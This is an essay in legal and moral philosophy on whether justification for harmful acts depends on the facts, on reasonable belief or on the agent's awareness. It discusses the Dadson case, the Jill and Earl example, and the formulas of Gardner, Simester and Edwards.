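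Defenders of reasonable belief reply by comparing two people whose situations seem the same to them. In 1984, the epistemologist Stewart Cohen imagined that a demon had secretly made our perception and memory unreliable. He found it untenable that none of our beliefs would then be justified, since we would be responding to our evidence just as well as before. Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath, whom Littlejohn quotes, apply the idea to action. Two people reach for a drink on the same strong evidence that it is gin, but one glass contains disguised petrol. Fantl and McGrath think both people are equally justified. If asked why he reached for it, the person with the petrol would defend his action as the one that made most sense, and he would be "providing a justification, not an excuse".

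The passers-by in Rescue and Doll can be such a pair. They see the same thing, reason in the same way and swing the hammer with the same care. If the one in Rescue is justified, it seems unfair to deny this to the one in Doll because of what a stranger left on the back seat. The dispute is over whether justification must depend only on what the two have in common. Everyone can agree that both acted rationally. Cohen treats "justified" and "rational" as "virtual synonyms", which would make both of them justified, but Littlejohn denies that the words are synonyms.

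Fantl and McGrath's example is also easier to accept because the unlucky man is about to drink the petrol himself. In Littlejohn's version, he is a host who serves it to a friend, and it is harder to say that he did nothing wrong. The passer-by in Doll is more like the host, because the window belongs to someone else. The comparison shows that she deserves as much credit for her judgment as the rescuer, but it doesn't show that the window's owner has no complaint.

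Anyone who calls her justified has to accept some awkward results. Greenawalt admits that morally identical acts in identical circumstances may fall into different categories because the agents believe different things, and that two people fighting each other may both be justified. Moral mistakes raise another problem. Alvarez and Littlejohn argue that factual ignorance excuses people in a way that moral ignorance does not, and a defender of reasonable belief will probably want a similar limit. Otherwise, a man whose upbringing and evidence made it reasonable for him to believe in honour killing would be justified in killing. But the defender then has to explain why a moral truth hidden from this man can make his act wrong if an equally hidden doll cannot make the passer-by's act wrong.

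Those who say that she has only an excuse must accept that they would have advised her to break the glass on the same evidence. Their view also has a strange implication if another passer-by sees the doll, takes it for a dying baby, and walks on because she is late for lunch. It implies that this passer-by was right to leave the window alone, although they can add that she is badly to blame for her reason.

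## The view that the justifying reason must also be the agent's reason

Gardner thought that neither the thief nor the passer-by in Doll was justified in breaking the window. He argued that an act is justified only if there is an undefeated reason for it and the agent acts for that reason. The thief had such a reason but did not act for it, and the passer-by in Doll acted for a reason that did not exist. Only the rescuer was justified, because a child was in danger and she broke the glass for that reason.

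Some writers distinguish "objective" justification, which depends on the facts, from "subjective" justification, which depends on the agent's reasons, and accept both as kinds of justification. Gardner thought that justification requires both together, and that neither alone justifies anyone even partially. He found the same requirement in the English case of *Dadson* (1850), in which a man shot at someone without knowing the fact that might have justified the shooting.

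### From guiding an act to motivating it

Gardner rejected the idea, which he associated with Kant, that reasons exist only to motivate people. That idea would make this conclusion easy to reach, but he objected that nobody can act for a reason *against* what she is doing. The owner's right to an unbroken window, for example, cannot be anyone's reason for breaking it. If reasons existed only to motivate, reasons against an act would have little force of their own, and real conflicts between reasons would be hard to explain. Gardner therefore accepted part of Robinson's view. He agreed that reasons are there to guide what we do, and that someone who does the right thing for an odd reason has still done what the reasons favoured.

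But a reason can guide what an agent does only by motivating her. If she wants to do what the reasons favour, she needs to know which motives to act on. Gardner answers that she should always act for some undefeated reason, which he calls a basic principle of practical rationality. The principle is sound because people who follow it are more likely to do what they ought to do, whether the reasons that apply to them are moral, legal or strategic.

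To be justified, an agent needs to act for only one undefeated reason. In a short restatement of the argument, Gardner imagines deciding whether to mow the lawn or finish writing a paper. If the reasons for mowing defeat the reasons for writing, he is justified in mowing simply because it is a nice day, even if he never thinks about the long grass, his need for exercise or the person who asked him to mow. But he is not justified if he mows at daybreak to annoy neighbours who don't deserve it, even if there are good enough reasons to mow at that hour.

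The thief gains nothing by citing the child in his defence, because the child was not his reason for acting. He should have acted for some undefeated reason, so he still has to say which one he acted for. If he can't name one, his defence fails. If he can, that reason justifies him without any mention of the child.

Even if acting for undefeated reasons is a good policy, it is doubtful that this makes it a condition of justification. A driver who throws away the map and reaches the right town by luck has navigated badly but still arrived. If acting for undefeated reasons matters only because it usually leads to the right act, it is not obvious why it should matter when someone does the right act without it. Gardner says that even a legal system aimed only at preventing harm should take motives into account, because people who use force to defend themselves prevent harm more reliably than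 people who use it out of spite. That is a good reason to encourage the better motive, but it doesn't show that a spiteful act was unjustified when it did prevent harm. To show that, Gardner has to assume that a justification is partly an assessment of the agent's reasoning, which Robinson denies.

### What counts for an act and what counts against it

Nobody can act for the reasons against her own act, so those reasons must count even though she does not act for them. Gardner concludes that harmful side effects can count against an act, as intended harms can, but "only desirable intended results can ever count in its favour". Suppose the thief's hammer also wrecks a laptop he had not seen. The damage counts against breaking the window even though he did not intend it. The child's rescue was also unintended, so it does not count in his favour.

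The asymmetry is less strict than it sounds. Gardner holds that when the reasons for an act defeat the reasons against it, *all* the permissible reasons for it are undefeated, including the trivial ones. Suppose a passer-by sees a cheap orchid wilting on the front seat of a car and breaks the window to save it, without noticing the child in the back. The orchid alone is not worth the window, but the orchid and the child together are worth far more, so saving the orchid becomes an undefeated reason, provided that it is a permissible reason to act on. She is then justified on Gardner's account, partly because of a rescue she did not intend. In the restatement, Gardner acknowledges that a reason may be undefeated only in combination with other reasons, but replies that an agent need not go through them all before she acts.

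The thief can't use this argument, because wanting someone else's bag is the wrong kind of reason. Gardner follows the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that a duty is a reason to do what it requires and also excludes some of the reasons against doing it, so that they cannot justify breaching the duty however strong they are. Gardner (2010), in *Justification under Authority*, gives the example of a promise to meet a friend for lunch. Even considerable inconvenience cannot justify breaking the promise, but stopping to save a drowning child probably can. Gardner thinks the criminal law by default excludes every reason for committing an offence and then readmits a few, such as self-defence and necessity. Someone who breaks a window for gain therefore acts for a defeated reason even if a child is inside.

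Critics object that this view confuses justification with moral credit. The criminal lawyer Glanville Williams objected to *Dadson*, arguing that the law governs conduct, "not purity of intention". Gardner replies that reasons vary in quality as well as strength. Any undefeated reason, even a banal one, will justify an act, but credit requires more. An agent might earn credit by acting skilfully, or by acting for a reason that is especially worth acting for, as when she supports a friend out of affection. A rescuer who breaks the glass clumsily and grudgingly is still justified if she does it because the child is in danger.

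### Three formulas and five cases

The orchid case resembles an objection that the criminal law theorist Andrew Simester made to Gardner in his book *Fundamentals of Criminal Law*. Edwards (2023), in *Justification and Motivation*, sets out their dispute and proposes a formula of his own. All three formulas state when an agent is justified in an act:

- Gardner: if and only if she acts for a reason, and it is an undefeated reason for the act.
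- Simester: if and only if she acts for a reason, and it is a *sufficient* reason for the act. A sufficient reason is one that it is permissible to act on and that, by itself, weighs at least as much as the reasons against.
- Edwards, who calls his the tripartite view: if and only if (i) she acts for a reason, (ii) it is an undefeated reason for the act, and (iii) she regards it as undefeated on reasonable grounds.

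An agent who regards a fact as an undefeated reason judges that it obtains, that it favours the act, and that nothing excludes or outweighs it. Her grounds are reasonable if, in making these judgments, she meets the standards that others can properly expect of her. According to Edwards, Simester's book suggests a laxer test for harms that an agent foresees but does not intend, under which she need only be aware that a sufficient reason exists.

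Edwards compares the formulas using cases about a surgeon and a woman under attack. The last column gives his view of whether she is culpable.

| Case | What happens | Justified for Gardner? | Justified for Simester? | Justified for Edwards? | Culpable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation 1 | A surgeon operates to save a patient's life. She has checked properly and believes that he consents, but he does not. | No | No | No | No |
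| Operation 2 | A surgeon operates to save a patient's life. She thinks his consent is irrelevant and does not check, but he does consent. | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Operation 3 | A surgeon operates to save a patient's life. She has checked properly and believes that he consents, and he does. | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Defender 2 | A man is about to push a woman aside and kill the person behind her. She does not know about the danger to that person, and kills him to avoid the push. | Yes | No | No | Yes |
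| Defender 3 | As in Defender 2, except that she knows about the danger to the other person and does not care. | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Operation 1 is a hospital version of Doll. An adult of sound mind may refuse treatment even if he will die without it, so without his consent the prospect of saving his life is an excluded reason. The surgeon's reason is therefore defeated, and she has no justification under any of the three formulas. She has an excuse, because she did everything she should have done to find out what he wanted.

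In Defender 2, the woman's own reason is far too weak to justify killing anyone. In *Justification as Excuse Plus*, Edwards assigns weights to the reasons in a case like this. The reason against killing the attacker weighs 99, the reason to save the other person weighs 100, and the reason to avoid a minor injury weighs 1. The two reasons in favour total 101 and defeat the reason against, so both are undefeated and she is justified under Gardner's formula. She is not justified under Simester's formula, because her own reason weighs only 1. The passer-by who wanted to save the orchid would also be unjustified under Simester's formula.

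Simester's formula fails to exclude the surgeon in Operation 2. Saving the patient's life is a strong enough reason to operate, and his consent makes it permissible to act on, so her reason is sufficient. But she would have operated even if he had refused. Edwards gives a numerical example of the same problem. Someone acts for a selfish reason that weighs 11, although she believes that other people's interests give her two reasons against the act, weighing 100 and 10. By luck, the weightier of the two does not exist, so her selfish reason is sufficient. A test based only on the actual weight of her reason therefore misses what was wrong with her decision.

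Edwards's third condition deals with both cases. The surgeon in Operation 2 has no reasonable grounds for thinking that she may operate, and the woman in Defender 2 has none for thinking that avoiding a push justifies taking a life.

Defender 3 is harder for him. The woman knows that someone else's life is at stake, so she seems to have excellent grounds for thinking that she may use lethal force. Edwards answers that, because she is indifferent to the other person, she can regard avoiding the push as a good enough reason only by treating it as no less important than the attacker's life. That doesn't seem to follow. She might think "I may kill him because he is about to commit murder" and then do it purely to avoid the push. The danger to the other person would then be her ground for thinking the killing permissible, but not her reason for killing. Similarly, the surgeon in Operation 3 relies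 on her patient's consent but operates to save his life. If the woman would have held back had nobody else been in danger, she seems to be justified on the tripartite view, but still not on Simester's formula. Edwards's verdict fits a woman who would have killed the attacker even if nobody else had been in danger.

The formula in the table is Gardner's earlier one. In the restatement, he wrote that how an agent recognises her reason as undefeated is "neither here nor there", but by 2010 he had changed his mind. In *Justification under Authority*, he holds that an act is not justified unless the agent would have had an excuse if her reason had turned out to be defeated. A doctor who has her patient's consent but does not know it fails this test. Edwards believes that Gardner came to hold the tripartite view.

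The change matters for lucky guesses. Suppose someone breaks the car window on a baseless hunch and there is a child inside. Gardner originally thought that a person who acts on a correct hunch acts for the fact she has guessed, and that this can justify her. Under the later condition she is not justified, because she would have had no excuse if the car had been empty.

### Success that comes from competence

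Edwards explains why justification should have these conditions by comparing it with basketball. A player's shot succeeds if the ball goes through the hoop, but the success is to her credit only if it results from her skill. If a gust of wind blows in a ball that was going to miss, she has scored by a fluke, however good she usually is. Edwards borrows the term "apt" from the epistemologist Ernest Sosa to describe a use of an ability that succeeds to the person's credit.

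He then applies this to responsible agency, which is the ability to see reasons and act on them. Someone who trips you because a seizure makes her leg kick out has not used that ability, so her act is neither justified nor unjustified. Someone who does use it succeeds if her act conforms to undefeated reasons, and she uses it aptly if her act conforms to them because she has judged competently. Edwards proposes that an act is justified if and only if it is an apt exercise of responsible agency. The surgeon in Operation 3 meets this condition. In Operation 1 she judges just as competently, but bad luck keeps her act from conforming to undefeated reasons. In Operation 2 she judges incompetently, and her act conforms to them by luck. (Other philosophers use competence to explain what it is to act for a reason at all.)

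The proposal also covers cases in which a blameless agent's act turns out well. Suppose the passer-by in Doll reasonably takes the doll for a child, and a real child is hidden under a blanket on the floor. Breaking the window is permissible relative to the facts, her evidence and her beliefs. On the tripartite view, she still lacks a justification, because the danger she acted on did not exist and she did not know about the real one. In Edwards's terms, she judged competently and succeeded, but she did not succeed *because* she judged competently.

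Many people will find this verdict harsh, and the analogy may not persuade them. It shows that finding a real child was luck, but not that such luck prevents an act from being justified, unless we already think justification resembles a skilled performance. The analogy may also seem to reintroduce the confusion between justification and credit that Gardner tried to avoid. But "credit" here means only that the success came from the agent's ability. A professional who makes an easy shot deserves credit in this sense, although nobody would praise her for it.

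Edwards also argues that a theory of justification should explain why it is better to be justified than merely excused, and that his proposal does. Culpability can't explain it, since neither a justified person nor an excused one is culpable. Permissibility can't always explain it either. Going out in the rain without an umbrella is permissible, but it is still better to have had a good reason for it than only an excuse. If justification is apt agency, the explanation is that succeeding through competence is better than competently failing. This is plausible, but someone who thinks the facts alone can justify an act can also say that it is better to do what the reasons favour than to have an excuse for not doing it.

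### Justified but culpable

The argument against Gardner's and Simester's formulas assumes, as Gardner and Simester both accept, that nobody who is justified in an act is culpable for it. Edwards calls this Exculpation. He adds that an agent is culpable if her act shows too little concern for the people it affects, and that her act shows too little concern if her reasoning responds too little to their interests. The surgeon in Operation 2 is culpable by this standard, so she cannot be justified, and any formula that implies she is must be wrong. The same argument works against the view that the facts are enough to justify an act, because the person in Defender 1 who kills a rival for a promotion and unknowingly saves many innocent people is also culpable.

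Edwards assumes Exculpation without arguing for it, because he takes it to be part of our ordinary idea of justification. This has some appeal. If the car's owner demands an explanation and the thief answers "I was justified", he seems to be claiming, falsely, that she has no grounds to blame him. Hurd would reply that the thief did the right thing but is still culpable, so his answer is true but misleading.

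The purpose of criminal defences may offer this view better support. Courts acquit people who have a justification or an excuse. If they do so because such people are not at fault, they should not grant a justification to someone who is at fault. But Edwards recognises that courts might acquit excused people because they are not at fault and justified people because they have done nothing wrong. He rejects one argument for this alternative, about when others may use force to stop an offence, but does not claim to have refuted every argument for it.

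He also argues that sheer luck cannot determine whether someone is at fault. The surgeon in Operation 2 should not escape fault just because her patient happened to consent. This seems right, but it does not establish Exculpation, since we could say that she is at fault whatever the patient wanted and that the operation was still justified. Simester (2025), in *On Criminal Law's Fundamentals*, treats outcomes similarly when he compares two assassins, one of whom misses because the victim happens to move his head. They are equally culpable, but they have done different wrongs, and he thinks the law should label their offences differently. The thief could likewise be as culpable as any other thief but have done less wrong, because his hammer saved a child.

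Without Exculpation, the surgeon in Operation 2 and the thief could each be justified and still culpable. Gardner's argument from rationality and Edwards's comparison with skill would still stand, since neither depends on Exculpation. But both treat "justified" as describing how well someone exercised her judgment as well as what she did. If we ask, as Baron does, whether the *person* was justified, her reasoning becomes relevant, but it does not follow that she must also be right about the facts.

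Anyone who keeps Exculpation must also accept an unwelcome consequence. If courts acquit only people who are not at fault, and the presence of a child has no bearing on fault, then it has no bearing on the verdict. Courts should acquit the rescuer and the passer-by in Doll on the same ground, and convict the thief of damaging the window whether or not he saved anyone. Edwards accepts that the difference between justification and excuse would not affect who is guilty, but he thinks it still matters to us as responsible agents. He reports that Gardner also thought defendants have an interest in presenting themselves in the best rational light.

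Simester finds it plausible that the question of fault comes before the question of permissibility, but denies that justifications are just a subset of excuses. His example is *Re A (Children)*, in which the English Court of Appeal allowed surgeons to separate conjoined twins. Without the operation, both would have died. The operation could save Jodie but would kill Mary within minutes. Simester says that the surgeons were without fault "only because it was justified". Edwards imagines that Jodie has an undetectable allergy to an antibiotic used in the operation, so that both twins die. Nothing then justifies the operation, but the surgeons are still not at fault. Edwards's argument seems stronger. In both versions, the surgeons are without fault because they operated on good evidence that they could save Jodie.

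### The careful agent who is mistaken

All three formulas give the passer-by in Doll an excuse at most. Gardner (2007), in *Reply to Critics*, admits there is something tragic in this, because a person can think acceptably about what to do, act on that thinking and still not act acceptably. But he insists that the passer-by has a full excuse and is not at fault. He also does not regard an excuse as demeaning. In the restatement, Gardner discusses women who kill after prolonged abuse and want the law to recognise that their despair was justified, even though the killing was not. A defence of diminished responsibility misses the point, because it casts doubt on whether they are responsible agents, whereas an excuse confirms that they are.

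Victor Tadros objects that if reasonable beliefs can never justify, nobody could be justified in taking a risk that turns out badly, because some further fact would always have made the risk not worth taking. Gardner replies that a risk might itself be a fact about the world, and so a reason for acting. If it isn't, he is willing to say that a reasonable gamble that fails is only excused. He also points out that many legal wrongs require recklessness or negligence, so a careful person who causes harm has often done no wrong.

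If risks are facts, Greenawalt's firefighter may have been justified in burning the houses, since there was a real risk that the forest fire would reach the town. The same reasoning would not justify the passer-by in Doll, because a doll is in no danger from the heat. Gardner would then have to treat the two differently, although both acted on good evidence and neither could have known better.

Tadros suggests that appearances could supply the missing reason. The doll looked like a baby, and perhaps that fact was a reason to break the window. Gardner answers that how something appears, in this sense, is just what people with reasonable beliefs would take it to be. The doll's appearance gave the passer-by a reason to *believe* that she should break the window, which is different from a reason to break it.

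Police arrests are a harder comparison for Gardner, because he agrees that an officer can be justified in arresting an innocent person on reasonable suspicion. He explains that an arrest is the use of a legal power, which changes what the suspect, the officer and other people may do. Reasonable suspicion is a condition for using this power validly, so an officer who has it is not mistaken about anything the law requires her to get right. In many common law countries, however, an ordinary citizen can validly arrest someone for a past offence only if the offence took place. If she is reasonably mistaken about that, she has only an excuse. Gardner also treats mistaken self-defence as an excuse, because a person who defends herself is not using a legal power.

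This explains the law, but it also shows that a rule can make good evidence part of what justifies an act. Parliament could empower the police to break into a car whenever they reasonably suspect that a child is in danger inside. An officer who acted as Lieutenant Short did would then be justified despite finding a doll. A defender of reasonable belief can ask why morality should not already give such a permission to anyone who has to act in an emergency. Gardner warns that if reasonable grounds for thinking an act justified were enough to justify it, then reasonable grounds for thinking that one had such grounds would also be enough, and so on, until almost nothing was required. But the law of arrest avoids this regress by requiring reasonable suspicion itself, not just reasonable grounds for thinking that one has it, and a moral rule about rescuing children could do the same.

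Whether it is fair to say that the passer-by has only an excuse depends partly on the consequences. Gardner says that tort law, which deals with claims for compensation, does not recognize excuses. If so, the passer-by might have to pay for the window, though after *Ashley* a reasonably mistaken self-defender might not be liable. Apart from that, she is like the player whose good shot the wind blew off course. The player missed, but nobody thinks less of her as a player. If "not justified" means no more than this, the passer-by has little to complain about. In ordinary speech, though, people usually mean it as a criticism, and she would probably take it as one.

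## Agents who do not know the fact that justifies them

The thief is in the opposite position to the passer-by in Doll, because the danger is real but he doesn't know about it. The child's danger plays no part in why he breaks the glass, since he would have broken it even if the back seat had been empty. Robinson would say that the thief was justified, while Gardner and Edwards would say that he was not.

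Such cases are rare outside the literature. Westen (2018), in *Unwitting Justification*, doubts that criminal law theorists could document any, except perhaps the 1850 English case *R v Dadson*.

### The constable and the wood thief

George Dadson was a parish constable in Cranbrook, Kent. According to the police magazine Top Cover, he was watching a copse from which people had been stealing wood when William Walters came out carrying some. Dadson called on him to stop, Walters ran, and Dadson shot him in the leg. The law allowed Dadson to shoot an escaping felon, but stealing wood was a felony only if the thief had at least two previous convictions. Walters had many convictions for theft, but Dadson learned of them only later.

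The court at Maidstone found Dadson guilty of wounding Walters with intent to cause grievous bodily harm. He appealed, arguing that Walters had in fact been a felon. The judges upheld the conviction because the felony was "not known to the prisoner at the time". In March 1851 Dadson went to prison for five days. The sentence may have been so short because of Walters's record, or only because Dadson was trying to do his job. Lawyers now speak of the Dadson principle, under which force is justified only if the person using it knows of, or believes in, the circumstances that justify it.

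Dadson's motive was closer to the justifying fact than the thief's. He fired to stop Walters escaping with stolen wood, and Walters's previous convictions made that a legally acceptable reason to fire. Under Gardner's earlier formula, the surgeon in Operation 2 is justified even though she does not know that her patient consents. Dadson therefore seems to be justified too, although Gardner cited the case in his own support. Gardner could reply that only a *felon's* escape is a reason to shoot, and that Dadson did not act for that reason. Dadson's conviction fits more easily with Gardner's later, stricter condition, because Dadson would have had no excuse if Walters had been a first offender.

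### Jill and Earl

Few people today would think that a man's record could justify shooting him over firewood, so theorists prefer invented cases. Westen calls a case one of unwitting justification when it meets four conditions:

1. A harms B.
2. A intends or knows that she is harming B, or is reckless or negligent about it.
3. The harm is proportionate, and it is necessary to protect A or others from imminent harm by B or from a greater evil.
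4. A does not intend or know this, and is not conscious that it is likely.

The name identifies the cases without implying that A should or should not have a defence. The second condition excludes people who are plainly innocent, such as a marksman at a shooting range who hits the bullseye and kills a terrorist who is hiding behind the target with a bomb. The thief meets all four conditions. He knowingly breaks the owner's window, the child will die unless someone breaks it, and he doesn't know that.

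The usual example comes from the philosopher Uwe Steinhoff. Jill has always wanted to murder Earl because she dislikes his nose. She sees him in a restaurant and shoots him dead. Unknown to her, Earl was about to murder an innocent business rival there, and killing Earl was the only way to stop him.

The modern debate over such cases began in 1975 with an exchange between Robinson and Fletcher in the *UCLA Law Review*. Robinson argued that nobody should be criminally liable unless they cause a net harm to society. Fletcher's reply, *The Right Deed for the Wrong Reason*, defended the requirement that the agent be aware of what justifies her action. He later wrote that Western legal systems agree in requiring "a justificatory intent" (quoted in Steinhoff 2020, *The indispensable mental element of justification*).

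Steinhoff thinks that many of them accept knowledge instead, and that knowledge should be enough. Suppose the thief had seen the child but still broken the window only to get the bag. He would have known the justifying fact without acting because of it, so he could pass Steinhoff's test but not Gardner's.

### Attempt or completed crime

Hardly anyone on either side wants Jill to go free. In what lawyers call an impossibility attempt, a person does everything she thinks a crime requires, but the facts prevent it from being that crime. For example, someone who shoots a pillow, thinking it is a sleeping rival, is guilty of attempted murder.

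Westen imagines two jurisdictions that both define murder as an *unlawful* killing with malice aforethought and share the Model Penal Code's rule on attempts. Jurisdiction X requires a person to be aware of the facts that justify her action, so Jill has murdered Earl. In jurisdiction Y, those facts justify the killing even if she is unaware of them, so it was lawful and not murder. But she is guilty of attempted murder in Y because she meant to kill him and believed she had no justification. She also meets the definition of attempt in X, since someone who commits the whole crime has done everything the attempt requires. The dispute is therefore over whether to convict her of murder or attempted murder. Similarly, the thief would be guilty of either damaging the window or attempting to damage it, and would be guilty of stealing the bag under either rule.

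This agreement has a gap because, as Westen notes, most jurisdictions limit attempts to people who act with purpose or knowledge. Suppose a teenager is carelessly throwing stones near parked cars, breaks the window by accident and so saves the child. If the facts justify the damage, he has not committed the offence of damaging property, and he did not attempt it either. Westen attributes the limit to administrative convenience and points out that many jurisdictions instead punish people who lack purpose or knowledge for reckless endangerment. But reckless endangerment normally concerns danger to people, so the teenager would probably escape liability.

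In *Replies*, Steinhoff (2018) says he has "no particular problem" with charging Jill only with attempted murder. If murder means killing someone who has a right not to be killed, she did not murder Earl, because he had forfeited that right by attacking. Steinhoff still denies that she was justified. Agreeing with Robinson about the charge therefore does not commit one to his theory of justification.

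### Why completed harm counts for more

The charge matters because the law usually punishes a completed crime more severely than an attempt. Westen (2019), in a working paper also called *Unwitting Justification*, reports that Antony Duff found the debate "irresoluble". Westen thinks it will remain so until the two sides ask why completed harm matters.

Some theorists hold that a criminal deserves more punishment if the harm occurs, so they have to accept that what people deserve depends partly on luck. Others hold that what people deserve depends only on what they tried to do, which conflicts with the practice of almost every legal system. Westen finds a middle position in Plato's *Laws*. On this view, a would-be murderer who misses deserves as much punishment as one who kills, but a community may choose not to impose all of it. The community grieves when the victim dies and feels relief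 when he survives, and its punishments should express that difference.

Jill's community can feel relief too. If people had known everything in advance, they would have wanted her to hit Earl, because otherwise he would have killed an innocent man. Westen therefore groups her with the murderer who misses, even though her victim died. He takes a similar view of Jack, who maliciously burns Jane's cornfield and happens to create the firebreak that saves the nearby town. Any sensible owner would rather lose a window than find a dead child in her car, so the thief belongs in this group as well.

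According to Westen, the community need not even be relieved, as long as it has no regret. In one of his cases, a mother diverts a runaway trolley to kill an enemy trapped on a side track, then discovers that her own child was on the main track. Steinhoff and the philosopher Jonathan Quong think a parent may knowingly divert a trolley from her child towards a stranger. Westen argues that if society does not regret the stranger's death, it cannot regret the enemy's, because the outcomes and alternatives are the same in both cases. But society can permit a parent to make this choice without being indifferent to the result, as another of Westen's cases shows.

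In one version of the bomber case, a crew of five is on a bombing mission that will save 100 civilians but kill five villagers. An earlier pass killed some animals, and the villagers shoot down the plane in revenge, not knowing that its next bombs would have killed them. If Steinhoff is right that they could have shot in self-defence, what they did was permissible on the facts. But the crew and the civilians die, so 105 people are dead instead of five, and society regrets that outcome. Westen accepts that the villagers might therefore deserve no reduction in their punishment, and might be guilty of homicide rather than attempted homicide.

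Relief and justification therefore do not always go together. If the facts are enough, they justify both Jill and the villagers, yet Westen's account may treat only Jill as having made an attempt. We can also feel relief when there is no act to justify. If lightning had struck Earl, his rival's family would have been just as grateful. Plato's idea may be a good reason for leniency towards Jill, and it can guide the choice of charge, but it explains our response to what happened, not whether her act was justified.

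### Steinhoff's case for requiring knowledge

Steinhoff holds that a person who uses defensive force is justified only if the objective conditions of self-defence are met and she knows that they are. He takes this knowledge to require a true belief held on good grounds. He makes four objections to the view that meeting the objective conditions is enough.

One argument concerns the meaning of "self-defence". In a passage that Westen quotes, Steinhoff imagines opening his umbrella because it is raining, just as someone jumps from a window above to crush him. The umbrella foils the attack, but hardly anyone would say that he had defended himself. Westen replies that "self-defence" can be a technical term in law, whatever it means elsewhere. Also, defending and rescuing are things people do on purpose, so the thief did not rescue the child, but that leaves open whether he was justified in breaking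 the glass.

Steinhoff also argues that, on the facts-alone view, Jill is guilty of nothing. Her killing of Earl and her attempt to murder him are the same act, and if that act was justified self-defence, it cannot also have been unjustified attempted murder. Westen answers that justification doesn't apply to completed attempts. For a crime such as homicide, we ask whether something justified the harm. But attempt is a crime of intent, so we ask whether the person intended to do something unjustified and acted on that intention. If so, nothing that happens later can justify the attempt. Westen imagines a shopkeeper who shoots to kill a fleeing shoplifter, knowing that the law forbids it, and misses. The shot brings the police, who notice a fire nearby and save many families, but the shopkeeper is still guilty of attempted murder.

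Steinhoff replies with a story in which an attempt does seem justified. A villain will destroy New York unless Kevin seriously tries to steal a painting by Matisse, and will also destroy it if he succeeds. Kevin readdresses the envelope containing the painting to his own house, loses all control over what happens next, and hopes that someone will intercept it. Bob makes the same kind of attempt because he wants the painting, unaware that Hong Kong will be destroyed if he doesn't try. Steinhoff says that his knowledge requirement explains why Kevin should go free and Bob should not, and that Westen's account cannot explain this.

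But Westen explains in a footnote that Kevin lacked the guilty mind required for an attempt because he believed his action was justified, while Bob had no such belief. On this account, awareness determines whether they are culpable rather than whether they are justified. Hurd divides the two questions in the same way.

Steinhoff then asks what Jill could be morally culpable *for* if morality allowed her to shoot. Scanlon's distinction between deciding badly and acting impermissibly suggests that she could be culpable for deciding badly, even though shooting was permissible. A man who visits his sick aunt only because he hopes for an inheritance does nothing wrong by visiting, but we think less of him. It is harder to explain why the state may imprison someone for a permissible act done with a bad attitude.

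Robinson originally explained that attempts in themselves do intangible harm to society. This makes the difficulty worse for him, because he makes net harm a condition of criminal liability, and any such harm would surely weigh less than the innocent life that Jill saved. As Steinhoff points out, Jill's attempt produced the same net benefit as her killing. Steinhoff therefore has a stronger case for accusing Robinson of incoherence than for accusing Westen or Hurd, who can hold that she should be punished without first finding that she did net harm.

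### Necessary force and useful advice

Steinhoff considers the objection from necessity the most serious. The law permits defensive force only if it is necessary, but Jill could have fired at exactly the right moment and angle for her bullet to hit Earl's in mid-air. She was physically able to hold the gun that way but did not know how to aim it. If her knowledge is irrelevant to justification, killing Earl was unnecessary, and so is practically every killing in self-defence. The same problem arises in Rescue if the car has a keypad lock, because the passer-by could have pressed the right digits.

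Westen replies that this would also be a problem for Steinhoff, who requires the defender's belief in necessity to be true. Westen also rejects this test of necessity. In his view, the necessary act is the mildest one that the defender was likely to carry out successfully, given her abilities and the probabilities at the time. Both are assessed by what society knows when it judges her, whether or not she knew them herself.

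Steinhoff thinks his own account can avoid the problem. He argues that we can be required to do only what we can do, so if we must *know* that our force is necessary, the law has to define necessity in a way that lets us know it. He sees no place for probabilities in a theory based only on the facts, because someone who knew all the facts would know what was going to happen.

He also doubts that Westen can say what has to be likely. Suppose a heavyweight boxer could easily knock out a much smaller attacker, but out of irrational fear has shot ten similar attackers dead. The boxer is very unlikely to use his fists next time, but that does not make shooting necessary. If we look instead at what he *could* do, Jill could have hit the bullet.

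Westen could answer by asking how likely each would be to succeed if they tried. The boxer would probably knock his attacker out. Jill, trying to hit a bullet in flight, would almost certainly miss. But this answer works only if we ignore some facts, such as the exact angle at which she would succeed. Like Ferzan's examples of risk, this suggests that a workable theory cannot rest entirely on the standpoint of someone who knows every fact.

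It does not follow that the agent must be aware of what justifies her. Steinhoff admits that one could consistently judge necessity from the standpoint of a reasonable observer without considering the defender's state of mind. Given that Earl was attacking, such an observer might agree that only shooting him would stop him, and Jill could then be justified even if she had not noticed the attack. Steinhoff thinks this combination of views makes little sense, but it avoids the absurd result about bullets.

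Steinhoff's remaining objection is about guidance. Suppose a man asks whether he may go into a full theatre and shoot at random. If the facts alone determine what is permissible, the answer seems to depend on whom he happens to hit. Westen says that an objectivist who accepts Plato's account would tell the man not to try to kill people if he believes, or ought to know, that he would be unjustified. Steinhoff replies that this only tells the man when he would be guilty, although he asked what he may do. He might be willing to become guilty to do the right thing.

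Steinhoff has the stronger case in this exchange, but the need for guidance supports only part of his view. It gives us a reason to require reasonable precautions, and therefore a reasonable belief, but it does not explain why the belief must also be true. The passer-by in Doll has taken every sensible precaution, so the requirement that the belief be true offers no further guidance. Steinhoff includes that requirement because someone who violates another person's right through a reasonable mistake has still violated it. This argument concerns what we owe the car's owner, and it would have to be convincing on its own.

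### A contradiction between two enemies

In *Unknowing Justification and the Logical Necessity of the Dadson Principle*, Russell Christopher (1995) defends the requirement of awareness by arguing, as Steinhoff explains, that a theory of self-defence based only on the facts leads to logical contradictions. If he is right, we need not compare intuitions about Jill.

A case from Westen shows how a contradiction might arise. Two enemies, a man and a woman, both armed, meet by chance. At the same instant, each decides to shoot the other. The woman draws slightly faster and kills the man as he is about to pull the trigger. Each is a threat to the other, but neither sets out to act in self-defence.

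Let *J* mean that she is justified and *E* that he is. Suppose that the facts alone matter, and that a person may use necessary force against an attack exactly when the attack is unjustified. It follows that:

*J* if and only if not *E*.

This is consistent so far, because one of them might be justified and the other not. But they are in the same position, and being slightly quicker doesn't seem to earn anyone a right to kill. So it is also true that:

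*J* if and only if *E*.

Together, these imply that she is justified if and only if she is not. The Dadson principle removes this contradiction. Under it, she is justified only when his attack is unjustified *and she knows about it*, and the same applies to him. Since neither knew, neither is justified.

Suppose instead that each sees the other taking aim and fires in order to survive. Each now knows of the other's attack, so the awareness requirement no longer rules out either justification. The two are still in the same position, and the contradiction returns. Steinhoff reports that Eduardo Rivera-López found a contradiction in some theories that do include a mental element. For this and other reasons, Steinhoff prefers not to rely on Christopher's arguments, though he agrees with their conclusion.

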